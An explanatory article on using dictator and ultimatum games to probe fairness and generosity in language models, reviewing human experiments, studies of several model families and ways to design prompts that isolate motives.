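# Money-splitting games as moral tests for language models

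## The games and the moral question they pose

The dictator game and the ultimatum game are experiments in behavioural economics in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Economists have used such games since the early 1980s to find out how much people care about what others receive. Since 2022, researchers have also run them on language models and treated the splits as evidence of fairness, generosity or self-interest.

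A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and generates new text in reply to a prompt, which is the text it receives. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, such as an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Software builds the reply by sampling, which means drawing each next piece at random according to probabilities the model has computed, so the same prompt can produce an offer of $40 on one run and $50 on the next.

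### Two ways to divide $100

In the dictator game, one player receives $100 (the stake) and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. If the first player gives $30, they keep $70. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, call the name a bit of a misnomer because only one person makes a decision.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of the $100, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts an offer of $30, the payoffs are again $70 and $30. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The proposer makes only one offer, and the players cannot bargain.

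Suppose players care only about their own money and know this about each other. A dictator who gives g dollars keeps 100 − g, so the dictator does best by giving nothing and keeping the $100.

The ultimatum game has two steps, and we can predict what self-interested players will do by starting with the second. A responder who is offered y dollars gets y by accepting and nothing by rejecting, so she accepts any offer above zero. If the offer is zero, she gets nothing either way, and the theory doesn't predict her choice. If offers come in whole dollars, the proposer can therefore offer $1, be certain that the responder will accept, and keep $99 of the $100. Any larger offer leaves the proposer with less, while an offer of $0 leaves him with either the full $100 or nothing, depending on whether the responder accepts. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining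 Experiments*, accordingly predict that a self-interested proposer offers no more than the smallest positive amount and that the responder accepts.

It matters that each player knows the other cares only about money. Suppose a responder plans to refuse anything under $40 and a proposer offers exactly $40. The proposer would lose by offering less, because the responder would refuse, or by offering more, because less would remain. The responder would lose by turning down the $40. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium, and Güth and Kocher point out that the same construction supports every possible split of the money. The $1 prediction still holds because the other equilibria rest on a threat that a responder who cares only about money would not carry out. Refusing $39 would cost the responder $39, so a proposer who knows the responder cares only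 about money will not believe the threat.

### Why a split is a moral dilemma

The dictator has to weigh personal gain against fairness to someone else. In the basic version, nobody has earned the money, so the second player's claim to it seems as good as the dictator's, but giving more to one player leaves less for the other. Güth and Kocher stress that the total stays constant unless somebody rejects an offer. In a game where cooperation increases the total, a player might cooperate just to avoid waste. A dictator who gives away $30 has no such reason, because the two players receive $100 in total however the dictator splits it.

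The responder faces a similar choice. A responder offered $10 out of $100 can accept, which leaves the proposer with $90, or reject, which leaves both with nothing. Someone who rejects the offer gives up $10 to prevent that split, and neither greed nor a dislike of waste can explain the decision. The proposer's motives are harder to infer, because someone who expects low offers to be rejected may offer $40 for entirely selfish reasons.

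Most dilemmas that researchers give language models differ from money-splitting games. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the respondent diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The respondent answers yes or no, is in no danger, and must weigh saving more lives against causing a death. In a money-splitting game, the respondent chooses how much to give away and profits by giving less. This amount is convenient for testing because it can shift by a few dollars when a researcher changes a word in the prompt. Researchers can also compare it with thousands of human splits, though the amount alone doesn't show why the respondent chose it.

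When a language model is the chooser, it has a stake only because the prompt assigns it one. No money changes hands, and the model has nothing to spend it on. Any conflict between gain and fairness is part of the role the prompt sets up.

### From bargaining theory to the laboratory

In 1961, the economist John Harsanyi analysed ultimatum games as bargaining in which one side can commit to a demand in advance. He concluded that a rational player would commit to the most extreme demand the rules allow. His conclusion was theoretical, and nobody tested it in this form for two decades.

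Werner Güth, then a new professor at Cologne, got 1,000 German marks for experiments at a workshop in September 1977. Earlier studies had found that people who divide a reward tend to do it fairly. According to Güth and Kocher, he wanted to know whether they would still do so if the other side could act too. He ran the experiments with two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, and their paper appeared in 1982.

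The economist Falk reports in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics* that, with stakes of 4 or 10 marks, all 21 proposers offered more than one mark. Seven offered half, and the average offer was 37 per cent of the stake. When the participants came back a week later, only two of 21 offered half and the average fell to 32 per cent, but responders rejected five of the offers. Experience had moved proposers towards the prediction, but they were still far from it.

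Generous offers might still be shrewd, so Güth and Kocher regard the rejections as the more damaging result, because people turned down real money too often for noise or confusion to explain. Economists responded with theories of social preferences, in which people care about others' payoffs as well as their own. A 1999 paper by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt presents one of the best known, which describes inequality aversion, a willingness to give up money to narrow the gap between two payoffs. Güth and Kocher count 27 mentions of the ultimatum game in that paper.

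That left open how much of a proposer's offer came from fairness and how much from fear of the veto. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) tested this by removing the veto. If only fairness motivated the offers, proposers in the ultimatum game and dictators would give the same amounts. The amounts differed when real money was at stake, and the paper concluded that fairness by itself cannot explain the offers.

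Self-interest did not fully explain people's choices either. In the experiment Bolton and colleagues describe, dictators and recipients sat in separate rooms, each pair was anonymous, and each participant played once. With $10 to divide, 79 per cent of dictators gave something and 20 per cent gave half. The most common gift was $3.

Forsythe and colleagues also ran both games without paying anyone. When they repeated the experiment, the paid results came out the same, but the unpaid ultimatum game gave different results. Human choices about imaginary money were thus less dependable than choices about real money, at least in the ultimatum game. This matters for tests of language models because models can only divide imaginary money.

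### The first games with language models

This part covers history, since the models involved are long out of date. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) gave dictator games to GPT-3, a model from OpenAI. He credits Aher and colleagues (2022) with an earlier test of whether GPT-3 reproduces people's decisions to accept offers in the ultimatum game.

Horton's games asked the chooser to pick between two fixed allocations instead of splitting a sum freely. In one game, the chooser got $400 either way and decided whether the other person got $400 or $750. In the original experiment, 31 per cent of the human participants picked the equal pair and most of the rest took the larger total. Horton ran the games with no added instruction, then with a sentence such as "You only care about fairness between players" before the prompt. The most capable version of GPT-3 picked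 the larger total when it had no instruction. It chose equality when told to care about fairness and its own payoff when told to care about itself. Smaller versions typically gave the same answer whatever the instruction.

A few words of instruction could therefore make the same model choose like an egalitarian or an egoist, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's character from its split. Horton, however, wanted cheap stand-ins for human subjects (all his experiments together cost about $50), and a stand-in that can take on any preference is useful. In a revision of the paper dated February 2026, Horton, Filippas and Manning call the GPT-3 results "woefully out-of-date" and report new runs on current models. Without instructions, some of these models choose the larger total and others tend to choose selfishly, so language models don't share a single default.

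In *Playing games with GPT*, first circulated in 2023, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) set out to learn what preferences about fairness and cooperation are embedded in artificial intelligence. They had GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, play the dictator game and compared its choices with those of people in laboratory experiments. GPT-3.5 leaned towards fairness even more than the human participants did. The paper treats the split as evidence about the model rather than a forecast of what people would do, and most of the moral testing since then has done the same.

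### An ultimatum game beside the trolley

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) used the ultimatum game as one of five dilemmas. They gave all five, in the same words, to eight models from eight developers, all released in 2025. Another was the trolley problem, with a second version in which the respondent must push a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley. In the Heinz dilemma, a husband can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he cannot afford. In the lifeboat dilemma, nine people need a boat that can save eight. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

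In the ultimatum game, each model was asked to divide $100 with another player, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The model was first asked for an analysis, then pressed for a clear choice if it didn't make one. Each model also stated its minimum acceptable offer, the smallest amount it would take as responder.

| Model | Offer | Minimum acceptable offer | Reason given, in brief |
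|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | $25 | $1 | Generosity; any gain is worth taking |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $30 | $20 | Fairness and the chance of acceptance |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro (Perplexity) | $30 | $20 | Balance of self-interest and fairness |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral) | $40 | $10 | Fairness over narrow self-interest |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | $40 | $20 | Insulting offers deserve rejection |
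| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | $45 | $20 | Near-equal division |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $50 | $20 | Equal split; unfairness deserves punishment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $57 | $20 | Best chance of acceptance |

No model came near the predicted offer of $1. The eight offers average just under $40, at the lower edge of the 40 to 50 per cent that Güth and Kocher report as typical for people. As a responder, only Llama matched the self-interested prediction, with a threshold of $1.

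A greedy proposer who expected to face a copy of itself would offer exactly the minimum it would accept, which is $20 for GPT-5. Comparing the two money columns shows that all eight models offered more than their own minimums, by margins ranging from $10 for GPT-5 and Sonar to $37 for Gemini. The margin might reflect fairness or caution about a responder who might have a higher minimum, and the item cannot distinguish between the two.

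Gemini made the most generous offer in the table, $57, but gave a strategic reason for it. The strategy is poor because people almost always accept an even split, so the last $7 barely raises the chance of acceptance. Gemini would seem the kindest of the eight models if judged by its offer alone, but its reason makes it seem calculating. Neuman and colleagues warn that the reasons are generated text and do not measure the computation that produced the offer.

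The ultimatum game has some practical advantages over the other dilemmas. All eight models said Heinz should steal the drug, and seven would divert the trolley, so those dilemmas barely distinguish the models. The ultimatum game produced six different offers. Mistral's model declined to choose in both trolley cases and in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did name a sum of money in the ultimatum game.

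The prisoner's dilemma results make it harder to take the offers as a sign of a general concern for fairness. Seven of the eight models ended up defecting. One of them, Grok, cited self-interest in a game played only once, yet it had offered half in the ultimatum game, which was also played only once. Neuman and colleagues attribute the agreement on defection to the payoff table, which shows that defecting is best for the individual player. It seems plausible that the models gave the usual textbook answer to each game.

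The table reports a single offer for each model, and the authors leave repeated sampling to future work. Part of the difference between $25 and $57 could therefore be chance, and it would be premature to rank the eight models by generosity. The authors also concede that famous dilemmas probably appear often in the training text, and their models readily recognised the standard ones. Horton had checked for this in 2023 by asking GPT-3 what share of the original participants chose the first option in four of his games. It answered 59, 57, 43 and 16 per cent, where the true figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52. He found the wrong answers somewhat reassuring, but added that the problem would grow as models became more capable.

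## Choosing a game that isolates one motive

A proposer who offers $40 out of $100 may care about the other player, may fear rejection, or may have picked a familiar number. To find out which, a researcher needs a game in which these motives lead to different offers. The standard dictator and ultimatum games separate some of the motives, and small changes to the rules separate others.

### What each choice measures

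Dictator giving is the simplest measure, because fear of rejection can't raise the amount. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of treating the share given as the degree of altruism. In its tests, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model gave an average of 46.4 per cent of the stake when the prompt assigned it no personality. Self-interest doesn't explain that figure, but the model's answers might reflect concern for the other player's payoff, a dislike of unequal payoffs, or a tendency to write "half" whenever a prompt mentions two people and a sum of money.

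An ultimatum offer is harder to interpret because it can reflect both generosity and fear of rejection. In *How does AI Distribute the pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) varied the stakes and told models that they were playing against either a human or another AI. Some offers were so high that the paper describes them as an "altruistic" mode, but the reasoning that accompanied those offers was about the risk of rejection.

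Running both games on the same model gives a third measure, the gap between its ultimatum offer and its dictator giving. Suppose a model gives 30 per cent as a dictator and offers 45 per cent as a proposer. If it is equally generous in both games, the veto accounts for the other 15 points. Forsythe and colleagues used this logic on people, and it works well when there is a gap. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found one in only five of ten models. A gap of zero is ambiguous. A model that already gives half as a dictator has little reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, since people rarely refuse half. But a model that has overlooked the veto will also make the same offer in both games. Asking the model what happens after a rejection would show whether it has overlooked the veto.

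A responder's minimum acceptable offer measures how much money she will give up to stop or punish an unfair split, not how generous she is. A responder who would accept $1 may be greedy for the dollar, forgiving, or unwilling to see $100 go to waste.

In the ultimatum game, refusing $19 out of $100 punishes the proposer and also cuts the gap between the payoffs from $62 to zero. In the related impunity game, the responder can still refuse her share, but the proposer keeps his either way. Refusing $19 there would widen the gap to $81, so a responder who wants to punish or equalise has no reason to refuse. A model that refuses $19 in both games may just be applying a rule of turning down unfair offers.

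There is some reason to suspect such a rule. Six of the eight models that Neuman and colleagues tested gave exactly $20 as the minimum they would accept, although their offers varied widely. If each model had independently weighed fairness against money, the minimums would probably have varied more. It seems more likely that the models picked up the figure from writing about the ultimatum game.

### How a selfish proposer can look fair

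The table uses invented acceptance probabilities for a proposer who cares only about money and is unsure what the responder will accept. His expected earnings are the amount he would keep multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts, which is what he would average over many such games.

| Offer (% of stake) | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if the responder accepts (%) | Expected earnings (% of stake) |
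|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 90 | 27 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 70 | 49 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |

A purely self-interested player would offer 40 per cent. An observer who saw only the offer might attribute it to a sense of fairness, because it is close to an even split.

The best selfish offer also depends on what the proposer expects the responder to accept. If he thought a 40 per cent offer had a 0.8 chance of acceptance instead of 0.9, he would expect it to earn 48, and an equal split would be his best selfish choice. If he thought the responder would accept anything, he would offer 10 per cent, the lowest offer in the table. When two models make different offers, they may therefore differ in generosity, or the text they learned from may have given them different expectations of how people respond.

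One remedy is to ask the proposer how likely each offer is to be accepted, then work out which offer would earn the most on average. With the beliefs in the table, a proposer who offers half gives up 4 points of expected earnings compared with the selfish optimum. Only those 4 points need further explanation. Generosity could explain them, but so could risk aversion, since some people would rather have a certain $50 than a 90 per cent chance of $60. A researcher could check for risk aversion by offering the same choice as a gamble with no second player. The method assumes that the chances a model states are the ones that shape its offer, which isn't guaranteed.

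A dictator game is preferable for studying generosity because the recipient can't retaliate against a low offer. The ultimatum game suits research on how a model behaves when the other side can retaliate.

### Multiplying the gift

In the ordinary dictator game, giving half the money makes the payoffs equal, but half is also the most obvious number to write down. The game therefore can't distinguish a preference for equality from habit, since either would lead a model to give $50.

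Researchers can separate the two motives by changing how much the recipient gets for each dollar given. If the dictator has $100 and the experimenter doubles whatever the dictator gives, a gift of g dollars leaves the dictator with 100 − g dollars and gives the recipient 2g.

- Self-interest still recommends giving $0.
- Equal payoffs require 100 − g = 2g, so g is $33.33 and each player ends up with $66.67.
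- The total is (100 − g) + 2g = 100 + g. It grows with every dollar given and reaches its maximum of $200 when the dictator gives away all $100.

Suppose the dictator has $100 and the recipient gets double whatever he gives. Giving $50 out of habit then fails to equalize the payoffs, maximize the total, or maximize the dictator's own payoff. He keeps $50 of a possible $100, the recipient gets $100, and the total is $150 of a possible $200.

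In general, if the experimenter multiplies the gift by m, equal payoffs require a gift of 100/(1 + m) dollars. Zhang and colleagues used multipliers of 0.25 and 4 in follow-up tests. The table shows how much to give under each aim at those values, with the ordinary game and the doubled gift for comparison.

| Multiplier | Self-interest | Equal payoffs | Largest total | Habit of halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
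| 0.25 | $0 | $80 | $0 | $50 |
| 1 (ordinary game) | $0 | $50 | any amount | $50 |
| 2 | $0 | $33.33 | $100 | $50 |
| 4 | $0 | $20 | $100 | $50 |

How a dictator's gift changes as the multiplier rises is more informative than any single amount. A dictator who wants equal payoffs gives less, because a smaller gift is enough to equalize them. One who wants to do the most good per dollar gives more, while one who splits the money in half out of habit keeps giving the same amount.

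Dodivers and Rafaï (2025), in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, applied this test to Brookins and DeBacker's finding that GPT-3.5 tends to give half. They repeated the original experiment and then varied the multiplier. They concluded that the model chose half because it was a focal point, a number that stands out, and that the choice shouldn't count as an expression of fairness. ChatGPT-4o, a later model, made different choices, which fitted altruism (concern for what the other player receives) better than a dislike of inequality. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they still show that the ordinary game made a habit look like a moral preference.

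Even a constant $50 isn't conclusive, though, because a dictator who wanted to maximise the product of the two payoffs would also give $50 at every multiplier, since (100 − g) × mg always peaks at g = 50. It would be surprising if GPT-3.5 had that aim, and habit is the simpler explanation, but the amounts alone can't rule it out. A $50 gift at only one multiplier is even weaker evidence. When gifts are doubled, $50 lies between the $33.33 that equalises the payoffs and the $100 that maximises the total, so a dictator who cared about both equal payoffs and a large total might choose it.

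### Letting the dictator take

In the ordinary dictator game, the worst thing a dictator can do is give nothing. Every other choice is a gift, and asking in the prompt how much to give hints that giving is expected. Some dictators may give a few dollars just to avoid the meanest option.

In the taking variant, the recipient also starts with some money, and the dictator may give or take. Doing nothing is therefore no longer the most selfish option. A dictator who gave only to avoid the most selfish option can now stop giving and still look decent, but one who cares about the recipient has no reason to give less just because taking is possible.

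Shenkman, Parshakov and Matkin, of the Higher School of Economics in Perm, Russia, ran both versions on ten models from the United States, China and Russia. They published the study in the *Journal of the New Economic Association* in 2026 as *Comparative analysis of large language models and human behavior in the Dictator Game*. The Russian news site Rambler reports that when the models could only give, they gave 41–68 per cent more than people did. When they could also take, they took 29 per cent less often than people did on average, and took smaller amounts when they did. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and LLaMA came closest to human behaviour, while Qwen and a model that Rambler calls GPT-4-mini were the most generous.

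The two results support each other. A model that leaned towards large numbers might give a lot, but that leaning would not make it take less often. The result from the ordinary game would be weaker alone, because generosity and habit are hard to tell apart when gifts are close to half the stake. Rambler puts typical human giving at 28–30 per cent, so the models, at 41–68 per cent more, would have given roughly 40 to 50 per cent.

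A figure like "41–68 per cent more than people" also depends on which people the models are compared with. Four members of the Perm group made a different comparison in a second article, *Gender differences in the dictator game* (Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues, 2026). Following an experiment from 1998, they gave five models descriptions of male and female participants and had them divide $10. The models gave $3.57 in male roles and $4.18 in female ones. The men and women in the original experiment had given $0.82 and $1.60, so the models gave between 2.6 and 4.4 times as much. The gap was this large because the human participants had given unusually little, while the models' gifts, at around 40 per cent of the stake, were typical for language models.

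Petr Parshakov, who led the project, cautions against taking the word "altruism" literally. In his view the models have no preferences, emotions or motivation of their own, and "behaviour that looks altruistic within the task" is a more accurate description. His team also examined how the models explained their choices. Explanations for larger gifts used words such as "trust", "fairness" and "equality", while those for smaller gifts used "rationality" or "maximum for myself". Like the reasons that Neuman and colleagues collected, these explanations don't show what produced the amounts.

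### Checking that the model prefers more money to less

All of these games assume that the giver would rather keep the money, since otherwise a gift is not a sacrifice. Economists can take this for granted with people, but they need to check it with a language model.

If a model gives away $50 of $100, a researcher can test why by removing the other player and letting the model choose any payment for itself between $0 and $100. If it picks $100, the earlier gift looks like a departure from self-interest. If it picks $50 again, the gift isn't evidence of generosity, because the model chooses the middle of the range even when nobody else benefits.

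Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, built their experiment around a control task of this kind. In December 2022 they tested four OpenAI models, first on a task where each model chose its own payoff from a given range and no one else was affected. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, chose the highest payoff in 92 per cent of trials, while the other three did so in only 16 to 19 per cent. The study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

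Each model then played dictator games with another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity as the recipient. For the three weaker models, the results are close to meaningless as evidence of altruism. These models usually left some money unclaimed even when they had no one to share it with, so giving money away doesn't show that they accepted a cost to help someone. The evidence is better for text-davinci-003, which took the most for itself when alone but shared in the dictator game at rates similar to those of people. It also gave considerably less to the experimenter or the charity than to other AI agents, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit of splitting money in half.

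The experiment was also meant to provide real incentives, so the payoffs were tokens, the units of text in which OpenAI charges for its models' services. This brings the design closer to a human experiment with cash, though a model has no more use for tokens than for imaginary money. The control task shows that the model's answers follow the rule "more is better" when nothing competes with it, but no payoff task can settle whether the model wants anything.

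A control works best when it differs from the real game only in having no other player. If the game divides $100 in whole dollars, the control should offer $0 to $100 in whole dollars, with otherwise identical instructions. Otherwise a researcher can't tell whether the model responded to the other player or to the new wording. Researchers also have to repeat the check for each model, because results varied between 16 and 92 per cent among one company's models.

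### Writing an answer or picking one

The format of the answer can matter as much as the rules of the game. A researcher can let a model name any division or have it pick from a short list. One might expect a model that values equality to favour an equal split in either format.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on ten problems from a 2007 experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. In each problem, a decision-maker distributes several indivisible goods, and sometimes a little money, among a few people who value the goods differently. The prompt gives everyone's valuations and asks for the fairest allocation. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

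These problems are harder than splitting $100 because fairness has several meanings that can conflict. Hosseini and Khanna constructed an example in which two people divide three goods, A, B and C. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving C to the first person and A to the second makes both payoffs 35 but discards B. Giving A and C to the first person and B to the second produces the largest total, 120, split 80 to 40. Giving A to the first person and B and C to the second yields 45 and 65, which is the best possible result for whoever ends up worse off.

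The table shows the percentage of allocations by people and by models that met each of four standards in the original ten problems. An allocation can meet more than one standard.

| Standard | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between payoffs | 30.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Nobody prefers another person's share | 43.8 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 38.6 | 25.8 |
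| Best result for the worst-off person | 34.4 | 33.3 | 24.1 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Largest total | 12.4 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 36.2 |

The difference is widest in the first row, where people minimised the gap in almost a third of their answers and every model did so in less than a tenth. GPT-4o came closest to people overall, but in the problems without money, the answers of every model, including GPT-4o, differed significantly from people's.

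In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. If each person receives the right good, the goods are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, and giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. Among the human participants, 55.1 per cent found this solution. GPT-4o gave it in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 2 per cent, while Claude and Llama never gave it.

The models chose equal allocations much more often when given a list of options, so these figures alone may understate how much they care about equality. Hosseini and Khanna took five problems, four from the original set and the constructed example, and listed four or five allocations for each. For the original problems, the options were the most common human answers. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal allocation in more than 60 per cent of its answers to every problem, and Claude did so in more than 70 per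 cent for all but one. In one problem, the equal allocation had appeared once in GPT-4o's 100 free answers and never in Claude's, but both models picked it more than 80 per cent of the time when it was listed.

A likely explanation is that the free answers tested the ability to find an equal allocation as well as the inclination to choose one. In their explanations, the models described giving out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely produces equal payoffs, and they often made logical errors. Equality is also especially hard to find in these problems because usually only one allocation has the smallest payoff gap, while many meet the no-envy standard. A model that searches badly will therefore choose a no-envy allocation more often than the most equal one, regardless of which it prefers.

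Not every model favoured equality when given the menu. Gemini chose the equal option in under 2 per cent of its answers and Llama in under 1 per cent, far below the 20 to 25 per cent that random picking would produce. In a further test with more unequal options, Gemini chose the most unequal one, with payoffs of 92, 45 and 20, in 93 of 100 answers to one problem. The menu thus revealed a difference between the models, all four of which had looked equally indifferent to equality in their free answers.

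Menus introduce their own distortions. A short list draws attention to solutions that a model might never have considered. When Hosseini and Khanna added the share of people who had chosen each option, the models' most frequent choices changed significantly. A menu can also leave out an important option. For example, when gifts are doubled, a dictator who wants equal payoffs can't achieve them by choosing from a list of $0, $50 and $100.

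The format should matter less for an ordinary split of $100, which takes almost no calculation. It could matter a good deal when gifts are multiplied. If gifts are doubled, for example, a model might aim for equal payoffs but write $50 because it fails to work out that the right amount is $33.33. Running the game again with the payoffs listed for each option would help show whether the model miscalculated or chose $50 out of habit.

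### Judging a split and living with it

In most of the Herreiner and Puppe problems, the decision-maker is an outsider who receives nothing. Self-interest can't affect the answer, so the choice shows what the outsider thinks is fair. In a dictator game, the person dividing the money has to keep less for himself to act on his idea of fairness.

Two of the ten problems have the same structure, except that the decision-maker is an outsider in one and a recipient in the other. Human participants' answers to the two did not differ significantly, but the models' answers changed when they became recipients. Hosseini and Khanna then kept one problem fixed and assigned the model to each recipient's role in turn. The model sometimes favoured itself and sometimes sacrificed its own payoff to benefit someone else.

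The models tended to maximise the total, regardless of who received it, unless the prompt explicitly told them to be fair. The prompts "What is the fairest way to divide this?" and "How do you divide this?" may therefore test different things, even when the goods and the people are identical.

Suppose a model, as an outsider, says that two strangers should split $100 equally, but then keeps $70 as a dictator. It has kept $20 more than its own standard of fairness allows. Another model might say that a fair division gives the dictator $70, and then keep $70. Both models give away $30, but only the first departs from what it called fair.

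## Setting the roles and the stakes

The writer of a money-splitting scenario chooses whose money the players divide, who the other player is, how much money there is, and whether the prompt tells a story around it. Most of these details shouldn't matter to a player who cares only about money, but they change language models' offers a great deal. One model offered nearly the whole stake in one version of the ultimatum game and about 3 per cent in another.

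### Playing for itself or advising someone

A researcher can prompt a model with "You have $100 to divide" or "I have $100 to divide, what should I do?" In the first version, a model that gives away $70 gives up its own money within the game, while in the second it recommends that the user give up theirs. A low offer can also be read more charitably in the second version, because a model that recommends offering $20 may be acting in the user's interest.

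Asking for advice is closer to how people use chatbots. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) chose it partly for that reason in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*. They also argued that GPT-3.5 could not answer for itself, because its training text contained no information about GPT-3.5. It is less clear how much the advice matters in practice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a decision with a chatbot, with another participant or with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what they did when money depended on it.

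A model can instead split money on a person's behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated the same gift as most appropriate whether a human or a model made it. A model can also stand in for a human participant. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) began every prompt with an instruction to respond as if human, so their results describe how models imitate people.

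### Six models in four pairings

Araujo and Uhlig ran an ultimatum game in which the model either played for itself or advised a human user, and the other side was either a person or another AI. They tested each of the four combinations at stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Five of the six models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and the sixth was GPT-5 mini, so the study covers none of the strongest models of its time.

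Each run started with no memory of earlier ones. The paper reports 50 runs for each combination of model, stake and pairing, reduced from an initial 100 because the answers varied so little. But its observation counts reach 1,600 for a model with 16 combinations, so most models evidently kept the full 100. The authors discarded incomplete answers and any in which the two shares did not add up to the stake. They used separate prompts to ask each model for the lowest offer it would accept.

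The table gives averages over all pairings and stakes. The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model.

| Model | Average offer (% of stake) | Average minimum acceptable offer (% of stake) | Change in offer for each tenfold rise in the stake (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 23.2 | 11.8 | +5.7 |
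| DeepSeek-R1 32B (DeepSeek) | 33.1 | 16.5 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44.1 | 10.0 | −9.3 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 62.3 | 46.7 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 67.9 | 36.3 | −13.2 |

GPT-5 mini came close to the self-interested prediction on both sides of the game. Llama 3.3 70B rarely made offers near its average of 44 per cent, though that average looks almost human. A regression, which estimates how much each feature of the prompt changes the offer, puts Llama's offer at about 92 per cent of a $10 stake when it plays for itself against an AI, and at about 20 per cent when it advises a person.

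That regression assumes advising has the same effect whoever is on the other side. A more detailed regression drops this assumption, and its coefficients give the following offers at the midpoint of the stake range. Llama 3.2 3B is missing because its fitted line for one pairing falls far below zero.

| Model | For itself, against an AI (%) | Advising a person, against an AI (%) | For itself, against a person (%) | Advising a person, against a person (%) |
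|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 1 | 18 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28 | 43 | 20 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30 | 10 | 50 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 3 | 73 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 62 | 67 | 62 |

Against both people and AIs, only GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B clearly offered less as advisers than when playing for themselves. DeepSeek's model offered a person about half in either role and lowered its offer only when advising against an AI. Gemma recommended offering an AI more than it offered one itself, but recommended offering a person much less. A study with only one kind of opponent would have reached a conclusion about Gemma that depended on which kind it used.

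Many prompts leave unclear whether the opponent is a person or software. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, wrote only "another player". If a model assumes a person in some runs and software in others, some of the variation in its answers comes from the ambiguous prompt.

Llama's offer of 99 per cent to another AI is strange enough to raise doubts about the answer form. The form had one field for the amount to "keep" and another for the amount to "distribute". The prompt had already said that the model had $10 "to distribute", so a model could misread the second field and enter the whole stake there. But Llama made tiny offers on the same form when given the advice prompts, so a misreading can explain only part of the result.

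### Spock, human and altruist

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock" mode, named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model offers almost nothing and accepts almost anything. In "Human" mode, it offers something near half and turns down low offers. In "Altruistic" mode, it gives away well over half. The same model can give answers in different modes. Llama 3.3 70B gave Altruistic answers when it played for itself against an AI and Spock answers when it advised a person in the same game.

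The models gave a short rationale with each answer. In Spock mode, they typically gave the textbook argument for a minimal offer. In one of the altruistic answers, Mistral's model advised a person facing an AI to keep $1 and give the AI $9, to be sure of getting something. That advice is too cautious to be useful, and the user would bear the cost.

The authors also criticize the game theory in some of the models' rationales, such as appeals to tit-for-tat in a single-round game and the claim that an altruistic split is an equilibrium. The models may have been right about the equilibrium, since any split can be one if the responder plans to refuse any smaller offer.

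According to the paper, the altruistic mode probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people's ratings of answers shape the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but the study did not compare any model before and after such training. This explanation also has to account for why the same training would leave Llama 3.3 70B so stingy as an adviser.

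### "Should" and "do"

The prompts for the two roles in this study also differed in wording. The advice prompt opened with "I need your help with an economic problem" and ended by asking how much the user *should* propose. The other prompt had no such opening and asked how much the model *does* propose. The drop from 92 to 20 per cent could therefore come from the role, from the word "should", or from the mention of an economic problem, which may lead the model to give the textbook solution.

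"Should" is also ambiguous. It can mean what is right or what is most profitable, and a model that interprets it morally will presumably recommend giving more. The responder prompts also contrast what the user "should accept" with what the model "would accept", but they lack the economic opening. Llama 3.2 3B set a minimum about 30 points higher as an adviser than when answering for itself, while Llama 3.3 70B set one about 10 points lower. Changing the wording and the role together therefore had no consistent effect, and these data cannot separate the effect of one from the other.

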